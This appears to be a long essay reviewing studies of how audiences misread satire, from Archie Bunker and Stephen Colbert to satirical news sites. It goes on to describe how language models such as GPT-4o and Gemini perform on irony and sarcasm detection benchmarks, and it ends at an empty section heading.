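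Neil Vidmar and Milton Rokeach tested that possibility in *Archie Bunker's Bigotry* (1974). They made two claims, which need separate evidence. The first was selective perception, in which people interpret a program to suit the views they already hold. The second was selective exposure, in which they choose programs they expect to agree with. CBS had also assumed some selective exposure, on the theory that the show's sixty million viewers were less prejudiced than the rest of the country. Vidmar and Rokeach predicted that its viewers would be more prejudiced, because prejudiced people who missed the satire would like Archie and keep watching.

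According to Johnson, the researchers gave questionnaires to 237 white pupils, aged 14 to 18, at a high school in a small midwestern American town, and interviewed 130 Canadian adults chosen from voting records. Six questions measured prejudice. For the Canadians, two of these were about Canadian Indians and French Canadians instead of black people. The researchers then split each sample at its middle score into high-prejudice and low-prejudice halves.

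Both halves found the show about equally funny and enjoyable. But in both countries the high-prejudice half were more likely to admire Archie over Mike and to think that Archie won in the end. Other differences were statistically significant in only one country. High-prejudice Americans were more likely to say that Archie made more sense than Mike, and high-prejudice Canadians were more likely to excuse his ethnic slurs. Low-prejudice Canadians were more likely to see that the show was making fun of Archie. As for selective exposure, the high-prejudice American pupils watched more often than the others.

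Retellings have simplified these results. A passage on Longreads states that "most bigoted viewers" did not perceive the program as satire. Johnson reports a difference between two groups, but most viewers in both thought that Mike made more sense than Archie. If 30% of one group and 15% of the other missed a joke, the difference would be large, but most people in each group would still have understood it. The high-prejudice viewers were also not necessarily bigots, because splitting a sample down the middle puts half of it in the high-prejudice group even if everyone in the sample is fairly tolerant.

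### Which claim held up

Other researchers soon repeated the work. John Brigham and Linda Giesbrecht surveyed black as well as white viewers in 1973 and published the study in 1976. Their second survey, in 1975, had similar results. Stuart Surlin measured dogmatism instead of prejudice. Dogmatism here means how far people's judgement of a statement depends on what they think of the person making it. He and Eugene Tate then repeated his survey in Saskatoon, Canada, and found generally the same results. Johnson also gave a dogmatism scale to pupils at a private school in Dallas, about a third of whom were Jewish.

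| Study | Participants | Did prejudiced or dogmatic viewers side more with Archie? | Did they watch more often? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vidmar and Rokeach | 237 American pupils, 130 Canadian adults | Yes, in both samples | Yes, among the Americans |
| Brigham and Giesbrecht | 118 white and 71 black adults in one Southern city | Yes among white viewers, no among black viewers | No |
| Surlin | 265 adult viewers in Athens, Georgia | Yes | Not measured |
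| Johnson | 90 pupils in Dallas | No | No |

The only sign of selective exposure came from the school in the Midwest, and Brigham and Giesbrecht did not find it in two surveys. Race mattered much more to who watched. In a 1972 national survey, *All in the Family* ranked second in popularity among white men and twenty-ninth among non-white men.

The link between prejudice and siding with Archie held up better, at least among white viewers, but most of the evidence does not show that it was due to selective perception. A viewer can admire Archie, or agree with him, and still understand what Lear meant. Brigham and Giesbrecht found that the more prejudiced white viewers were more likely to think the program would harm race relations. This suggests that they did not see the show as defending their own opinions, although they may have had other reasons for expecting harm.

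Surlin found that highly dogmatic viewers tended to agree with the characters they liked and disagree with the ones they disliked, so those who were fond of Archie tended to share his opinions. Less dogmatic viewers could like Archie and still think he was wrong. Hobson had worried that a lovable bigot would make bigotry attractive, and she may have been right about dogmatic viewers. For everyone else, liking Archie is weak evidence of how they understood the show.

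### What the questions could not measure

Only a few questions in these surveys asked directly about the satire, and Johnson's figures suggest that even those, which he borrowed from Vidmar and Rokeach, did not work well. None of his own hypotheses about dogmatism was supported, which is not very surprising with 90 pupils, but the plain counts of their answers are more useful than his statistical tests.

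Of the 89 pupils who answered, 84 said that Mike made more sense than Archie. Only 7 pupils agreed with Archie, although 41 liked him. These answers suggest that hardly anyone in the school had mistaken the show for a defence of bigotry. But when Johnson asked which character the program made fun of most, only 34 named Archie, while 47 named his wife, Edith, and 8 named Mike. When asked who was the butt of most of the jokes, 49 chose Mike and only 17 chose Archie.

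These pupils probably answered the question as it was put. A researcher who treated "Archie" as the right answer would conclude instead that most of them had missed the satire. Archie spends much of each episode insulting Mike and Edith, so they are the butt of most of the jokes the characters tell. Archie is the butt of the program as a whole, but the questions did not distinguish between the jokes and the program. Because the questions were based on the producers' intention, viewers were marked wrong for describing what was on the screen.

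The surveys also do not establish the direction of cause and effect. Vidmar and Rokeach thought that prejudiced viewers first misread the satire and then became regular viewers because the show seemed to support their views. But they questioned each person only once, and the results would have been the same if the pupils had started watching for the jokes and then picked up Archie's opinions. Something else might also explain both the prejudice and the regular viewing, such as having a father who talked like Archie and always had the show on.

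For *Archie Bunker in a Foreign Culture* (1976), Wilhoit and de Bock followed a national sample of 503 Dutch people through eight broadcasts of the series. They measured ethnocentrism, intolerance of other ways of life and authoritarian views about parenting on separate scales, and asked separately what people watched, how they interpreted it and what they remembered afterwards. Following the same people over time and measuring these things separately can distinguish selective exposure from selective perception much better than a single questionnaire can.

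The survey results still depend on who chose to watch. People who could not stand Archie had probably switched channels, and those who stayed may have been unusually fond of him or of arguing with him. To find out how a cross-section of people would read the show, a researcher would have to choose the viewers, as the interviewers did when they showed the Mr. Biggott cartoons to 160 men. Later researchers examined selective perception in political satire, most notably in a study of *The Colbert Report*, whose host stayed in character as a conservative pundit with no one like Mike to contradict him.

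## Studies of viewers and readers of political satire

*The Colbert Report*, which ran on the American channel Comedy Central from 2005 to 2014, was modeled on *The O'Reilly Factor*, a right-wing talk show on Fox News. Stephen Colbert, a liberal, played a blustering conservative host who shared his name. A viewer who took the host at his word would make a value inversion, mistaking the views Colbert was mocking for views he held.

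LaMarre, Landreville and Beam (2009), in *The Irony of Satire*, tested whether conservatives were more likely to make this mistake. Their results were narrower than the finding often attributed to them in later accounts, that conservatives did not get the joke. LaMarre herself rejected that summary.

### The interview with Amy Goodman

The participants were 332 undergraduates at a large university in the American Midwest, who took part online for extra credit in their communication courses. Their average age was 21, and more than two-thirds called themselves political independents. All of them watched the same three-minute clip, in which Colbert interviewed Amy Goodman, the host of the left-wing news program *Democracy Now!*

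Colbert introduced Goodman as a "super liberal lefty" and told her that conservatives were right and liberals were wrong. They then argued about the Iraq war. Goodman said interviews with thousands of troops and veterans showed that most wanted to withdraw, and Colbert called her sample unscientific. She criticised the work of journalists "embedded" with military units, and he replied that those journalists knew more about what was happening on the ground.

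The students placed themselves on a seven-point scale from very liberal to very conservative. Three questions measured how literally they took Colbert: whether he meant what he said about groups like *Democracy Now!*, whether he was only pretending to joke and really thought liberals were wrong, and whether he was using satire and was "not serious at all" (scored in reverse). The students also answered questions about his politics and whether he was funny.

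LaMarre and colleagues used regression to estimate how the answers varied with ideology among students of the same sex, race, age, household income and party who had watched the show equally often. In the table, B is the change in the predicted answer for each step towards the conservative end of the scale. The first two rows combine several questions, so their figures are not directly comparable with the others.

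| What students thought of Colbert | B | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| He meant what he said about liberals | 0.377 | 0.077 |
| He disliked liberalism | 0.246 | 0.044 |
| He was conservative | 0.119 | 0.043 |
| He was a Republican | 0.089 | 0.047 |
| He was funny | 0.017 | 0.044 |

More conservative students were more likely to think that Colbert meant what he said and shared their politics, although the result for "Republican" just missed statistical significance. Ideology made no detectable difference to how funny they found him. Students who had watched the show more often took him less literally, which is consistent with people learning a performer's real views from repeated exposure.

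### How much ideology explained

The link between ideology and a literal reading is modest, but unlikely to be due to chance. The other characteristics together accounted for 16.8% of the variation in how literally students took Colbert, and ideology added 6.3 percentage points. The other characteristics accounted for 4.3% of the variation in whether students thought he was conservative, and ideology added 2.4 points.

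On a five-point scale where 3 meant neutral, the predicted score for whether Colbert was conservative was about 2.7 for a very liberal student and 3.4 for a very conservative one, other things being equal. Both are close to neutral. LaMarre and colleagues wrote that liberals saw Colbert as just kidding while conservatives saw him as a fellow conservative, which makes a difference in degree sound like two opposite readings. They did not report how many conservatives misread him.

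Sex made more difference than politics to how literally viewers took Colbert. Women took him more literally than men did, and the gap was as large as that between viewers four steps apart on the ideology scale. LaMarre and colleagues had no theory to explain this, and their account of political loyalty would not predict it.

The researchers called the study an experiment, but it was a survey that included a video. Everyone saw the same clip, and political ideology can't be randomly assigned, so conservatives may have differed from liberals in some other way that affected their answers. The researchers also asked about Colbert's politics before showing the clip, so the later answers may partly reflect his reputation. The regression tables cover only 297 of the 332 students. For the "Republican" question, B is 0.089 in the text but 0.113 in the table. The text is probably right, because its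 figures produce the stated p-value of 0.06, while the table's would produce about 0.01.

In a further analysis, the researchers tried to show that misreading Colbert affects what people believe. Students tended to share whatever opinion of embedded journalists they attributed to him, and once the researchers controlled for this attributed opinion, ideology no longer predicted the students' own. The researchers tentatively suggested that perceptions of Colbert had influenced conservatives' attitudes. But students who already approved of embedded journalists may simply have assumed that Colbert agreed with them. The same questionnaire measured both opinions, so it cannot show which came first.

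### Who the joke was on

LaMarre complained on the WNYC Studios radio program *On the Media* that the press had widely misinterpreted the results. She said conservatives understood that Colbert was parodying a conservative but thought his real target was liberals. She compared him to someone who makes a cutting remark and then says "just kidding", leaving everyone to wonder whether he meant it.

In an example from the program, Colbert had made a spoof advertisement about "a giant, gay storm", mocking one by the National Organization for Marriage, which opposed same-sex marriage. The organization's president, Maggie Gallagher, responded that she had always thought he was "pretending to pretend to be a conservative". This matches the reading LaMarre described, in which the parody disguises sincere agreement, though Gallagher may have been joking too.

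If LaMarre is right, these viewers noticed the irony but inverted Colbert's values because they mistook its target. Detecting irony in the interview would therefore not be enough for a program to identify Colbert's politics.

The published figures are consistent with her explanation but don't prove it. Conservatives and liberals found Colbert equally funny, but people can laugh at a pundit they think is sincere, and the average rating was slightly below neutral. The question about whether Colbert was using satire and "not serious at all" is especially unhelpful because it combines two claims. A viewer who thought he was using satire to make a serious point against conservatives would have had to disagree, and the scoring would have counted that correct reading as a literal one. Researchers had made a similar mistake with Archie Bunker when they asked who was the butt of the jokes.

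### Motivated processing or ordinary inference

LaMarre and colleagues attributed their results to motivated processing. They drew on experiments by Emily Balcetis and David Dunning, who showed people ambiguous figures, such as one that could be either the letter B or the number 13. People tended to see whichever interpretation brought them a reward, apparently without realising it. In the same way, a conservative watching Colbert's deadpan performance might see the joke as being on liberals.

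But conservatives could reach that conclusion without wanting it to be true. LaMarre and colleagues quote Colbert asking what was wrong with the ice melting, since Greenland might turn green. The conservative radio host Rush Limbaugh had made much the same argument in earnest, so someone who listened to Limbaugh would have good reason to think Colbert might mean it too.

The earlier example of three readers with different expectations can be extended to include motivation:

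log(odds of sincerity after watching) = log(odds before) + log(likelihood ratio) + m.

The likelihood ratio is how many times more likely a sincere pundit would be to give the performance than a satirist would. The last term, m, is the effect of what the viewer wants to be true, and is zero for someone who judges only by the evidence. Conservatives may have expected more pundits to be sincere, found Colbert's lines less odd, or wanted him on their side. Each of these would raise the total, and because the survey measured only the total, it can't distinguish between them.

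Brewer and McKnight (2015), in *Climate as Comedy*, went further by randomly assigning clips. In 2013 they showed each of 424 students about a minute of *The Colbert Report*, Jon Stewart's *The Daily Show*, or a program about the search for Bigfoot. Both comedians reported that a sceptical physicist, with funding from the conservative Koch brothers, had concluded that global warming was real. Stewart was openly sarcastic, with air quotes and meaningful looks. Colbert stayed in character and acted shocked at the news. The students then said what they thought the comedian they had watched believed about global warming.

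| Student's politics | Colbert: happening | Colbert: unclear | Colbert: not happening | Stewart: happening | Stewart: unclear | Stewart: not happening |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liberal | 65% | 19% | 15% | 73% | 15% | 12% |
| Moderate | 40% | 47% | 13% | 67% | 24% | 10% |
| Conservative | 41% | 38% | 22% | 61% | 33% | 6% |

Ideology was a statistically significant predictor of how students interpreted Colbert, but not of how they interpreted Stewart. Brewer and McKnight took this as evidence that Colbert's ambiguity had left room for bias. Ordinary inference would produce the same result, because clear cues should outweigh viewers' prior expectations. The contrast between the two men is also weaker than it looks, because conservatives were less likely than liberals to recognise Stewart's view as well, by 12 percentage points, and the Stewart group was smaller.

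The percentages are more informative than the test. Only 22% of conservatives, probably about nine people, thought Colbert denied global warming, compared with 15% of liberals. The two groups differed more in how many students were unsure. Moderates recognised Colbert's view no more often than conservatives did, which is hard to explain purely by motivation because moderates had no conservative loyalties to protect. Liberals may simply have known Colbert better, since they were more likely to watch him.

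To separate the explanations, a researcher would have to vary expectations and motives independently. Brewer and McKnight suggested having one unfamiliar actor perform the same material in different styles, which would remove the effect of a comedian's reputation. The researcher could then vary expectations by telling some viewers that nine of the actor's last ten broadcasts were sincere, and others that only one was. To vary motives, the researcher could follow Balcetis and Dunning and promise a randomly chosen half of the viewers a small prize if the actor turned out to be sincere, and the other half the same prize if he turned out not to be. Everyone would also earn money for a correct answer. Because the prize conditions would be assigned at random, any difference they made to how viewers read the actor would be due to motivation.

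The researcher could also ask viewers how likely a sincere pundit would be to say each line. If ideology no longer predicted interpretation after controlling for these estimates and viewers' expectations, ordinary inference would explain most of the gap. A cash prize is a weaker motive than political loyalty, so finding no effect from the prize would not rule out motivation.

An obvious alternative is to find a conservative who mocks liberals by impersonating one, and see whether liberals misread him. LaMarre told WNYC that she had not found anyone suitable, because viewers already knew the politics of conservative comedians such as Glenn Beck. The comparison would show whether only conservatives misread this kind of satire, but not why they do. Liberals know more sincere liberals than conservatives do, so familiarity could explain their misreading as well as motive could. The best evidence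 for motivated processing is still the interviews about Mr. Biggott, in which some prejudiced men seemed to understand the point and then lose it.

### Changes in viewers' opinions

Satire can also affect an audience's own opinions. In a 2008 experiment described in *The New Republic*, the political scientists Jody Baumgartner and Jonathan Morris showed more than 800 students clips of Colbert, clips of *The O'Reilly Factor* on the same subjects, or no clips. The subjects included American policy on torture and a scandal involving the Republican congressman Mark Foley.

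The students who watched either Colbert's parody of O'Reilly or O'Reilly's own show became more sympathetic to conservative views than those who watched nothing. They had more faith in Republicans to manage the economy and felt more warmly towards President George W. Bush. Colbert's viewers were also more likely to agree that politics was sometimes too complicated for someone like them to understand.

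Baumgartner and Morris thought that many young viewers had absorbed Colbert's explicit message and missed the implicit one. The loss of confidence suggests that some were puzzled rather than fooled. Viewers could also have changed their opinions without misreading him, since someone who knew he was acting could still find some of his many jokes about the weaknesses of liberals persuasive. Others may have warmed to Bush because they enjoyed watching a pundit who adored him, as Trollope warmed to Barry Lyndon. The students answered immediately afterwards, so the effect may not have lasted until the next day.

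In Brewer and McKnight's experiment, Colbert moved viewers the other way, making them more certain that global warming is happening. On a nine-point scale of certainty, the Bigfoot group averaged 6.32, Colbert's viewers 6.83 and Stewart's 6.91, and the effect did not vary detectably with ideology. The two results are compatible if viewers respond mainly to the facts and arguments they hear, though this is a guess that neither experiment tested. Colbert's clip about warming combined a true report that a sceptic had changed his mind with a foolish reaction to it, and viewers could accept the report and ignore the reaction. His usual routine offers fewer facts of that kind and many more conservative arguments.

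Baumgartner and Morris (2011), in *The 2008 Presidential Primaries and Differential Effects of 'The Daily Show'*, looked for the same pattern outside the laboratory by surveying 4,961 students at American public universities in December 2007. Among students with similar politics and news habits, those who watched Colbert on more days of the week tended to rate Republican presidential candidates higher, and those who watched Stewart more tended to rate them lower. Each extra day of Colbert was associated with a rating of Rudy Giuliani 0.11 points higher on a ten-point scale, and each extra day of Stewart with a rating 0.20 points lower. Neither show was related to ratings of John McCain.

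These results are hard to trust because the two shows ran back to back and mostly had the same audience. The correlation between watching one and watching the other was 0.87. When two measures are that similar, regression estimates depend on the few people for whom they differ, and small quirks in the data can give the two estimates opposite signs. Baumgartner and Morris recognised the problem and reported that the results held when they compared only people who watched one show more than the other. Even then, people who preferred Colbert to Stewart might already have liked Republicans more.

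### Satirical stories believed as news

Colbert's viewers at least knew they were watching television comedy. Readers of *The Onion* or *The Babylon Bee*, satirical websites that imitate news articles, may see only a shared headline. Kelly Garrett, Robert Bond and Shannon Poulsen surveyed Americans every two weeks for six months in 2019 to study belief in such stories. Each survey asked about ten false political claims from stories spreading on Facebook, and 48 of the 120 claims came from satire.

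In *Comparing beliefs in falsehoods based on satiric and non-satiric news*, Poulsen, Bond and Garrett (2023) analysed answers from 480 Democrats and Republicans. On average, 7% of participants called a satirical claim "definitely true", compared with 9% for other falsehoods. The figure was about 16% for the most widely believed satirical claim and below 3% for some others.

Some of these people probably did not believe what they said. In a later survey, the team asked about false statements it had invented, and an average of 4% of respondents called them definitely true. Poulsen and colleagues attribute such answers to people who endorse anything that helps their party. Subtracting that 4% would leave about 3% who sincerely believed the average satirical claim and 5% who sincerely believed the average claim of other kinds. This correction is rough because the invented statements came from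 a different survey in a different year.

The researchers described the same project for the public in *Too many people think satirical news is real*, published by Ohio State News. They report that members of both parties failed to recognise *The Babylon Bee* as satire, Republicans more often. For eight of 23 claims from the site, at least 15% of Republicans were confident that the claim was true. Democrats were more often fooled by claims from *The Onion*, and almost one in eight Democrats was certain that Kellyanne Conway, an adviser to President Trump, had questioned the value of the rule of law.

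Poulsen and colleagues showed participants each satirical headline as a plain statement, without the joke, the picture or the name of the site. Someone who called the statement true might have read the original and missed the joke, heard the claim from a friend, or met it for the first time in the survey and found it plausible. The surveys therefore measure how many people believe a claim that matches a satirical story, not how many readers mistake satire for news. The researchers make this distinction too, and acknowledge that removing the humour may have made the claims easier to believe.

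Simple wishful thinking fits the party differences on some individual claims, but not the overall pattern. *The Babylon Bee* had invented a hostile remark about Jews by the Democratic congresswoman Ilhan Omar, and 20% of Republicans called it definitely true, compared with 7% of Democrats. Across all 120 claims, Republicans believed more falsehoods than Democrats did, but this gap was smaller for satire. People were also less inclined to believe satirical claims that helped their own party than neutral ones, whereas with other falsehoods they favoured their own side.

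Poulsen and colleagues speculate that people find jokes against their opponents funnier and so dismiss them as jokes. That could explain the answers of people who had seen the original story, but the survey statement was not funny. Perhaps the satirical claims that helped a party were also more extreme.

For anyone collecting values, believing a satirical story is often a smaller mistake than misreading Colbert. A reader who believes the story about Omar has a false belief about her, but still understands that its author wants readers to think badly of her. In the terms used for unreliable narrators, the story misreports, but it portrays her unfavorably whether it is read literally or as satire.

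In 2019 a site called *Alternatively Facts* published a story about a proposed amendment to Alabama's new restrictive abortion law. In the story, a Democratic politician wanted to make unmarried men have vasectomies, which doctors would reverse when the men married. The author was presumably attacking the law by applying similar control to men. A reader who took the story as news could conclude that the politician really wanted compulsory vasectomies, and miss the criticism of the law. About 7% of Democrats and 6% of Republicans called the claim definitely true. The survey questions covered only whether the event had happened, so we don't know what those people thought the author valued.

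Poulsen and colleagues were most worried that people tended to believe a story's claim more strongly when the story had received more likes, comments and shares on Facebook. This link was stronger for satire. Repeated exposure may make satirical claims seem true, or people may share the most believable ones. Copies of a story may also lose the name of the site that published it.

### Labels

Telling readers that a post is satire seems to work better than telling them it is false. Garrett and Poulsen's "Flagging Facebook Falsehoods" (2019), according to Ohio State University's announcement of the paper, reports two studies in which people were more likely to see inaccurate Facebook posts as false when the posts were labeled as humorous than when they were labeled as disputed by fact-checkers. According to Ohio State News, people were also less willing to share posts with a satire label, found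 the source less credible and valued the warning.

This is probably because the label "satire" explains why someone would publish a false statement, while "false" leaves the reader to guess. Poulsen and colleagues note that corrections generally work better when they address the reason for the mistake. In the Bayesian example, a trustworthy label would lower the reader's estimate of the probability that the author is sincere to nearly zero, so even the reader who began at 95% would no longer take the article literally.

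The studies measured whether labels stop people believing false statements, not whether labels help them understand satire. By LaMarre's account, conservative viewers of Colbert's interview already knew that he was joking. They needed to know whom he was joking about, and a label marking the interview as satire would not have told them. Because readers find labelled sources less credible, some might also ignore the satirist's serious point along with the invented facts. A label that read "satire of conservative pundits, by a liberal comedian" would be much more useful, but somebody would have to interpret the satire correctly before writing it.

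## Tests of language models on irony and sarcasm in short texts

People won't write a label like "satire of conservative pundits, by a liberal comedian" for every ironic passage in a library, but a language model might if it could tell which passages are ironic. Computer scientists have tested programs on detecting irony since about 2010, mostly with tweets and forum comments, which are short, plentiful and often sarcastic. In the usual test, the program reads one text and classifies it as ironic or not.

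### Whose label counts

To mark a model's answers, researchers need to know which texts are ironic, and they have usually used one of two methods to find out. The easier one is to collect tweets whose writers added "#sarcasm", delete the tag and treat the remaining text as sarcastic. *iSarcasm* (Oprea and Magdy, 2019) lists several problems with this method. The tag also appears in sincere tweets about sarcasm, such as "#sarcasm annoys me!" Untagged tweets count as sincere, although many people would never label a joke. People who do add the tag may be those who fear that readers would otherwise miss the irony, so the tagged tweets may be unrepresentative.

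The other way to label texts is to pay people to read them and vote. These annotators usually know nothing about the author, and their backgrounds affect their answers. Oprea and Magdy describe a study in which Indian linguists relabelled tweets that Americans had labelled. Annotators disagreed more across nationalities than within them.

Labeling tweets by their sarcasm tags and by annotators' judgments can give very different results. For one well-known dataset, researchers collected tweets with and without sarcasm tags, removed the tags and had annotators label the tweets. Oprea and Magdy could still retrieve 1,832 of them. The annotators had labeled 486 (58%) of the 831 tagged tweets as not sarcastic, and only 26 of the 1,001 untagged tweets as sarcastic.

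*Exploring Author Context for Detecting Intended vs Perceived Sarcasm* (2019) distinguishes intended sarcasm, where the text is sarcastic from the author's perspective, from perceived sarcasm, where it is sarcastic from the perspective of someone in the audience. Perceived sarcasm may be what matters to a website operator who wants to know how users will react to a post. Anyone trying to learn an author's values needs to know what the author intended, and a vote among readers who don't know the author is only indirect evidence of that.

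### Asking the authors

For their own dataset, Oprea and Magdy asked Twitter users for links to one sarcastic tweet and three sincere ones that they had posted at least two days earlier. The users also had to explain the sarcasm and rewrite the sarcastic tweet plainly. One user had thanked a writer for being "so entertaining" at a book signing. She explained that the writer had berated her for supposedly lying about a flight to Singapore. In her plain version, she said she was angry about being embarrassed in front of a large audience.

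The final dataset has 777 sarcastic tweets and 3,707 sincere ones. For the part they used for testing, Oprea and Magdy also had three annotators vote on each tweet, and chose annotators of the same gender and country to keep cultural differences small. They then scored the annotators against the authors with the F-score,

F = 2PR / (P + R),

where P (precision) is the share of the tweets called sarcastic that really were, and R (recall) is the share of the sarcastic tweets that the annotators found. A perfect score is 1. The annotators got 0.616. The best of several detection programs, which had reached as much as 0.874 on older datasets, got 0.364.

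Some of that fall occurs because the F-score depends on how common sarcasm is. A program that catches 80% of sarcastic tweets and wrongly flags 20% of sincere ones scores 0.80 if half the tweets are sarcastic, but 0.58 if 17% are, as in iSarcasm. Even so, 0.364 is still poor, since a program that called every tweet in the dataset sarcastic would score about 0.30.

A linguist also read each user's explanation of why their tweet was sarcastic and rejected the tweet if the explanation was unclear or unjustified. The dataset is missing 459 of the 1,236 tweets that users had offered as sarcastic but only one of the 3,708 sincere tweets, so the linguist apparently overruled more than a third of the people who said they had been sarcastic. Some of them may have misunderstood what "sarcastic" means, and others may have explained real sarcasm badly.

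### From SemEval-2018 to GPT-4

The most widely used test, SemEval-2018 Task 3, is older than iSarcasm. For this public competition, Cynthia Van Hee, Els Lefever and Véronique Hoste provided 4,792 tweets, half of them ironic. They found the tweets through irony hashtags, and linguistics students labelled them by hand, so the labels reflect perceived irony. Several studies from 2025 and 2026 still use these tweets.

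Psychologists test understanding of irony differently, using a short story to supply the context. In an invented example, Anna's brother promises to be on time and arrives an hour late. "You're always so punctual," she says. The reader must then say whether Anna thinks her brother was on time. In a control version, he arrives early and she means it. James Strachan and colleagues gave GPT-4 short irony stories in 2024, and it did well compared with people.

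Such stories are easier than tweets in one important way, because they state the facts that contradict the remark. In Kao and Goodman's weather experiment, a listener who looked only at the weather would have understood the speaker fairly well. Similarly, a model that knew people resent being kept waiting could answer the question about Anna correctly from the brother's arrival time alone, without recognising irony.

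*Large Language Models for Subjective Language Understanding*, a survey by Song, Gao and colleagues (2025), describes a study in which GPT-4 was about as good as people at judging sentiment, emotional intensity and political stance, but had trouble with sarcasm.

### Prompts, agents and training

Much of the recent work changes the prompt to get better answers from an existing model. Yi, Xia and Long (2025), in *Irony Detection, Reasoning and Understanding in Zero-shot Learning*, tested GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Flash on six datasets, including iSarcasm and SemEval-2018, without showing the models labelled examples ("zero-shot"). When asked only whether a text included irony, the models had average F-scores of 0.45 and 0.48. These scores give equal weight to ironic and sincere texts, and tossing a coin would have scored about 0.48.

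They then asked the model how to identify irony and used its answer to write three longer prompts. The first had the model look for a part of the text that conveys the opposite of what the author means. The second listed conditions under which a text is not ironic. The third had the model give a probability of irony and answer yes only if it was at least 0.7. A majority vote among the three raised the average to 0.71 for both models, close to the 0.73 or 0.74 of smaller models trained on each dataset. On three of the six datasets, however, one of the prompts used alone beat the vote, so the voting itself added less than the higher average suggests.

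*CAF-I* (Liu, Zhou and Hu, 2025) divides irony detection among five copies of GPT-4o. One examines the context and can search the web, one compares the literal and implied meanings, and one looks for rhetorical devices. These three then read one another's analyses and reconsider their own. A fourth copy combines their verdicts, and a fifth can send the case back once. The table gives percentage scores for this system, GPT-4o answering a plain question, GPT-4o using a prompt called "graph of cues", and DC-Net, an older program trained for the task.

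| Method | Online debates, first set | Online debates, second set | Television dialogue | SemEval-2018 tweets | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DC-Net | 66.4 | 77.9 | 71.4 | 69.6 | 71.3 |
| GPT-4o, plain question | 70.1 | 72.0 | 65.8 | 63.2 | 67.8 |
| GPT-4o, graph of cues | 62.9 | 61.3 | 69.9 | 74.0 | 67.0 |
| CAF-I | 73.7 | 76.8 | 74.7 | 80.0 | 76.3 |

CAF-I was best on average, and its largest gain over a plain question was on the tweets. Liu and colleagues took the other rows from earlier publications without rerunning those methods, so differences in set-up may account for part of the gap. The web search may also be a problem, because it could in principle find the original tweet with its hashtag still attached. The "graph of cues" prompt raised GPT-4o's score by 11 points on the tweets but lowered it by 11 points on the second set of debates, which shows the risk of choosing a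 prompt based on one dataset.

Training a model on labelled examples works well as long as the test comes from the same dataset. Yi and colleagues trained three small language models on each of two datasets of English tweets, iSarcasm and SemEval-2018. The models scored between 0.69 and 0.78 when tested on the dataset they had trained on, but between 0.43 and 0.55 when tested on the other. The datasets differ in who supplied the labels and in how common irony is, and the models had evidently learned patterns from one that were of little use on the other.

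Ahmad, Hussain and colleagues (2025), in *Irony Detection in Urdu Text*, translated 1,950 Reddit comments from English into Urdu and trained several models on them. The best, Llama 3 8B, reached an F-score of 94.6%. The comments appear to be the same ones on which Yi and colleagues trained models in English, with scores of 60% to 65%. Llama 3 is a larger model, but BERT, which both teams used, also scored much higher in Urdu, at 79% compared with 60% in English. Translation alone probably wouldn't make irony so much easier to detect. The translators may have made the irony more obvious while trying to preserve it, or a flaw in the experiment may have given away the answers. Until someone explains the difference, the Urdu score is weak evidence that models understand irony in that language.

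### Sincere text mistaken for irony

A model can score well on ironic texts by calling nearly everything ironic. *Enhancing Sentiment Classification and Irony Detection in Large Language Models* (Schmitt, Schwerk and Lempert, 2026) makes this easy to see because it reports results separately for ironic and sincere tweets. It tested GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash on a sample of 1,000 tweets from SemEval-2018. The last column below, calculated from the paper's figures, gives the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely the model was to answer "ironic" for an ironic tweet than for a sincere one.

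| Model and prompt | Ironic tweets recognised | Sincere tweets recognised | Likelihood ratio of "ironic" |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, plain question | 80% | 67% | 2.4 |
| GPT-4o-mini, four examples | 78% | 73% | 2.9 |
| GPT-4o-mini, step-by-step reasoning | 87% | 47% | 1.6 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash, plain question | 99% | 6% | 1.1 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash, four examples | 93% | 28% | 1.3 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash, step-by-step reasoning | 88% | 37% | 1.4 |

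With the plain question, Gemini called 94% of the sincere tweets ironic, which made its answers almost useless. The wording may be partly responsible, because the prompt asked whether a text contained "ironic or sarcastic elements", and a loose reading of that phrase fits most texts.

Reasoning step by step helped Gemini but made GPT-4o-mini worse. In one tweet, a basketball fan called it "kind of amazing" that Denver had got two players in exchange for one. GPT-4o-mini correctly called the tweet sincere when it answered directly. When it reasoned first, it suggested that "amazing" could imply surprise, which could point to a disparity between the players' values and so could be ironic, and it called the tweet ironic. The reasoning prompt included a worked example of an ironic tweet, which might have encouraged such answers. But when Schmitt and colleagues asked for reasoning without any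 example, GPT-4o-mini did even worse, recognising only 38% of sincere tweets. Booth noticed that skilled readers sometimes find irony where the author intended none, and a model that must produce an argument before answering seems able to make the same mistake.

Older prose is closer to what a program would find in a library. Cohen, Manrique-Gómez and Manrique (2025), in *Historical Ink*, tested GPT-4o on 2,734 passages from nineteenth-century Latin American newspapers, which three experts had labelled. These labels, too, record perceived irony, because the writers are dead and can't be asked what they meant. GPT-4o found 80% of the ironic passages, but only 24% of the passages it flagged as ironic were labelled that way. The paper's figures imply that about one passage in ten was ironic. For every 1,000 passages, GPT-4o would flag about 340, of which about 260 would be sincere.

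Cohen and colleagues had tried to prevent this by explaining the historical setting in their prompt and telling GPT-4o not to count political opinions, poetic language or anything without humorous intent as ironic. These exceptions were not enough, and a model that followed them would have to misclassify "war is kind" as sincere. A smaller Spanish model, trained on passages from the collection, had the opposite fault. It found only 34% of the ironic passages, though it was right 80% of the time when it reported irony. Its overall accuracy was 91%, but a program that never reported irony would have been right about 90% of the time.

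False positives matter a great deal if a program uses the answers to correct its record of people's values. The invented counts of opinions about two practices, one much discussed and the other defended mostly in mockery, show how much. Suppose a program has GPT-4o-mini's error rates with the plain question, so it flags 80% of ironic passages and 33% of sincere ones. It could reverse the opinion it recorded from each flagged passage, or leave those passages out.

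| Estimated support for the practice | Much-discussed practice | Practice defended mostly in mockery |
|---|---|---|
| True support | 9% | 5% |
| Literal count | 19% | 65% |
| Flagged passages reversed | 35% | 27% |
| Flagged passages left out | 13% | 40% |

Reversing the flagged passages improves the estimate for the mocked practice but makes the estimate for the much-discussed one worse than ignoring irony would. It turns 267 of the 810 sincere rejections into endorsements and corrects only 80 ironic endorsements. Leaving the passages out improves both estimates and is probably the better policy for a detector this poor, but it relies on the detector flagging sincere passages on both sides equally often. If the detector tends to mistake unpopular opinions for irony, the program will leave out the people who sincerely hold them.

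### From a yes or no to what the author meant

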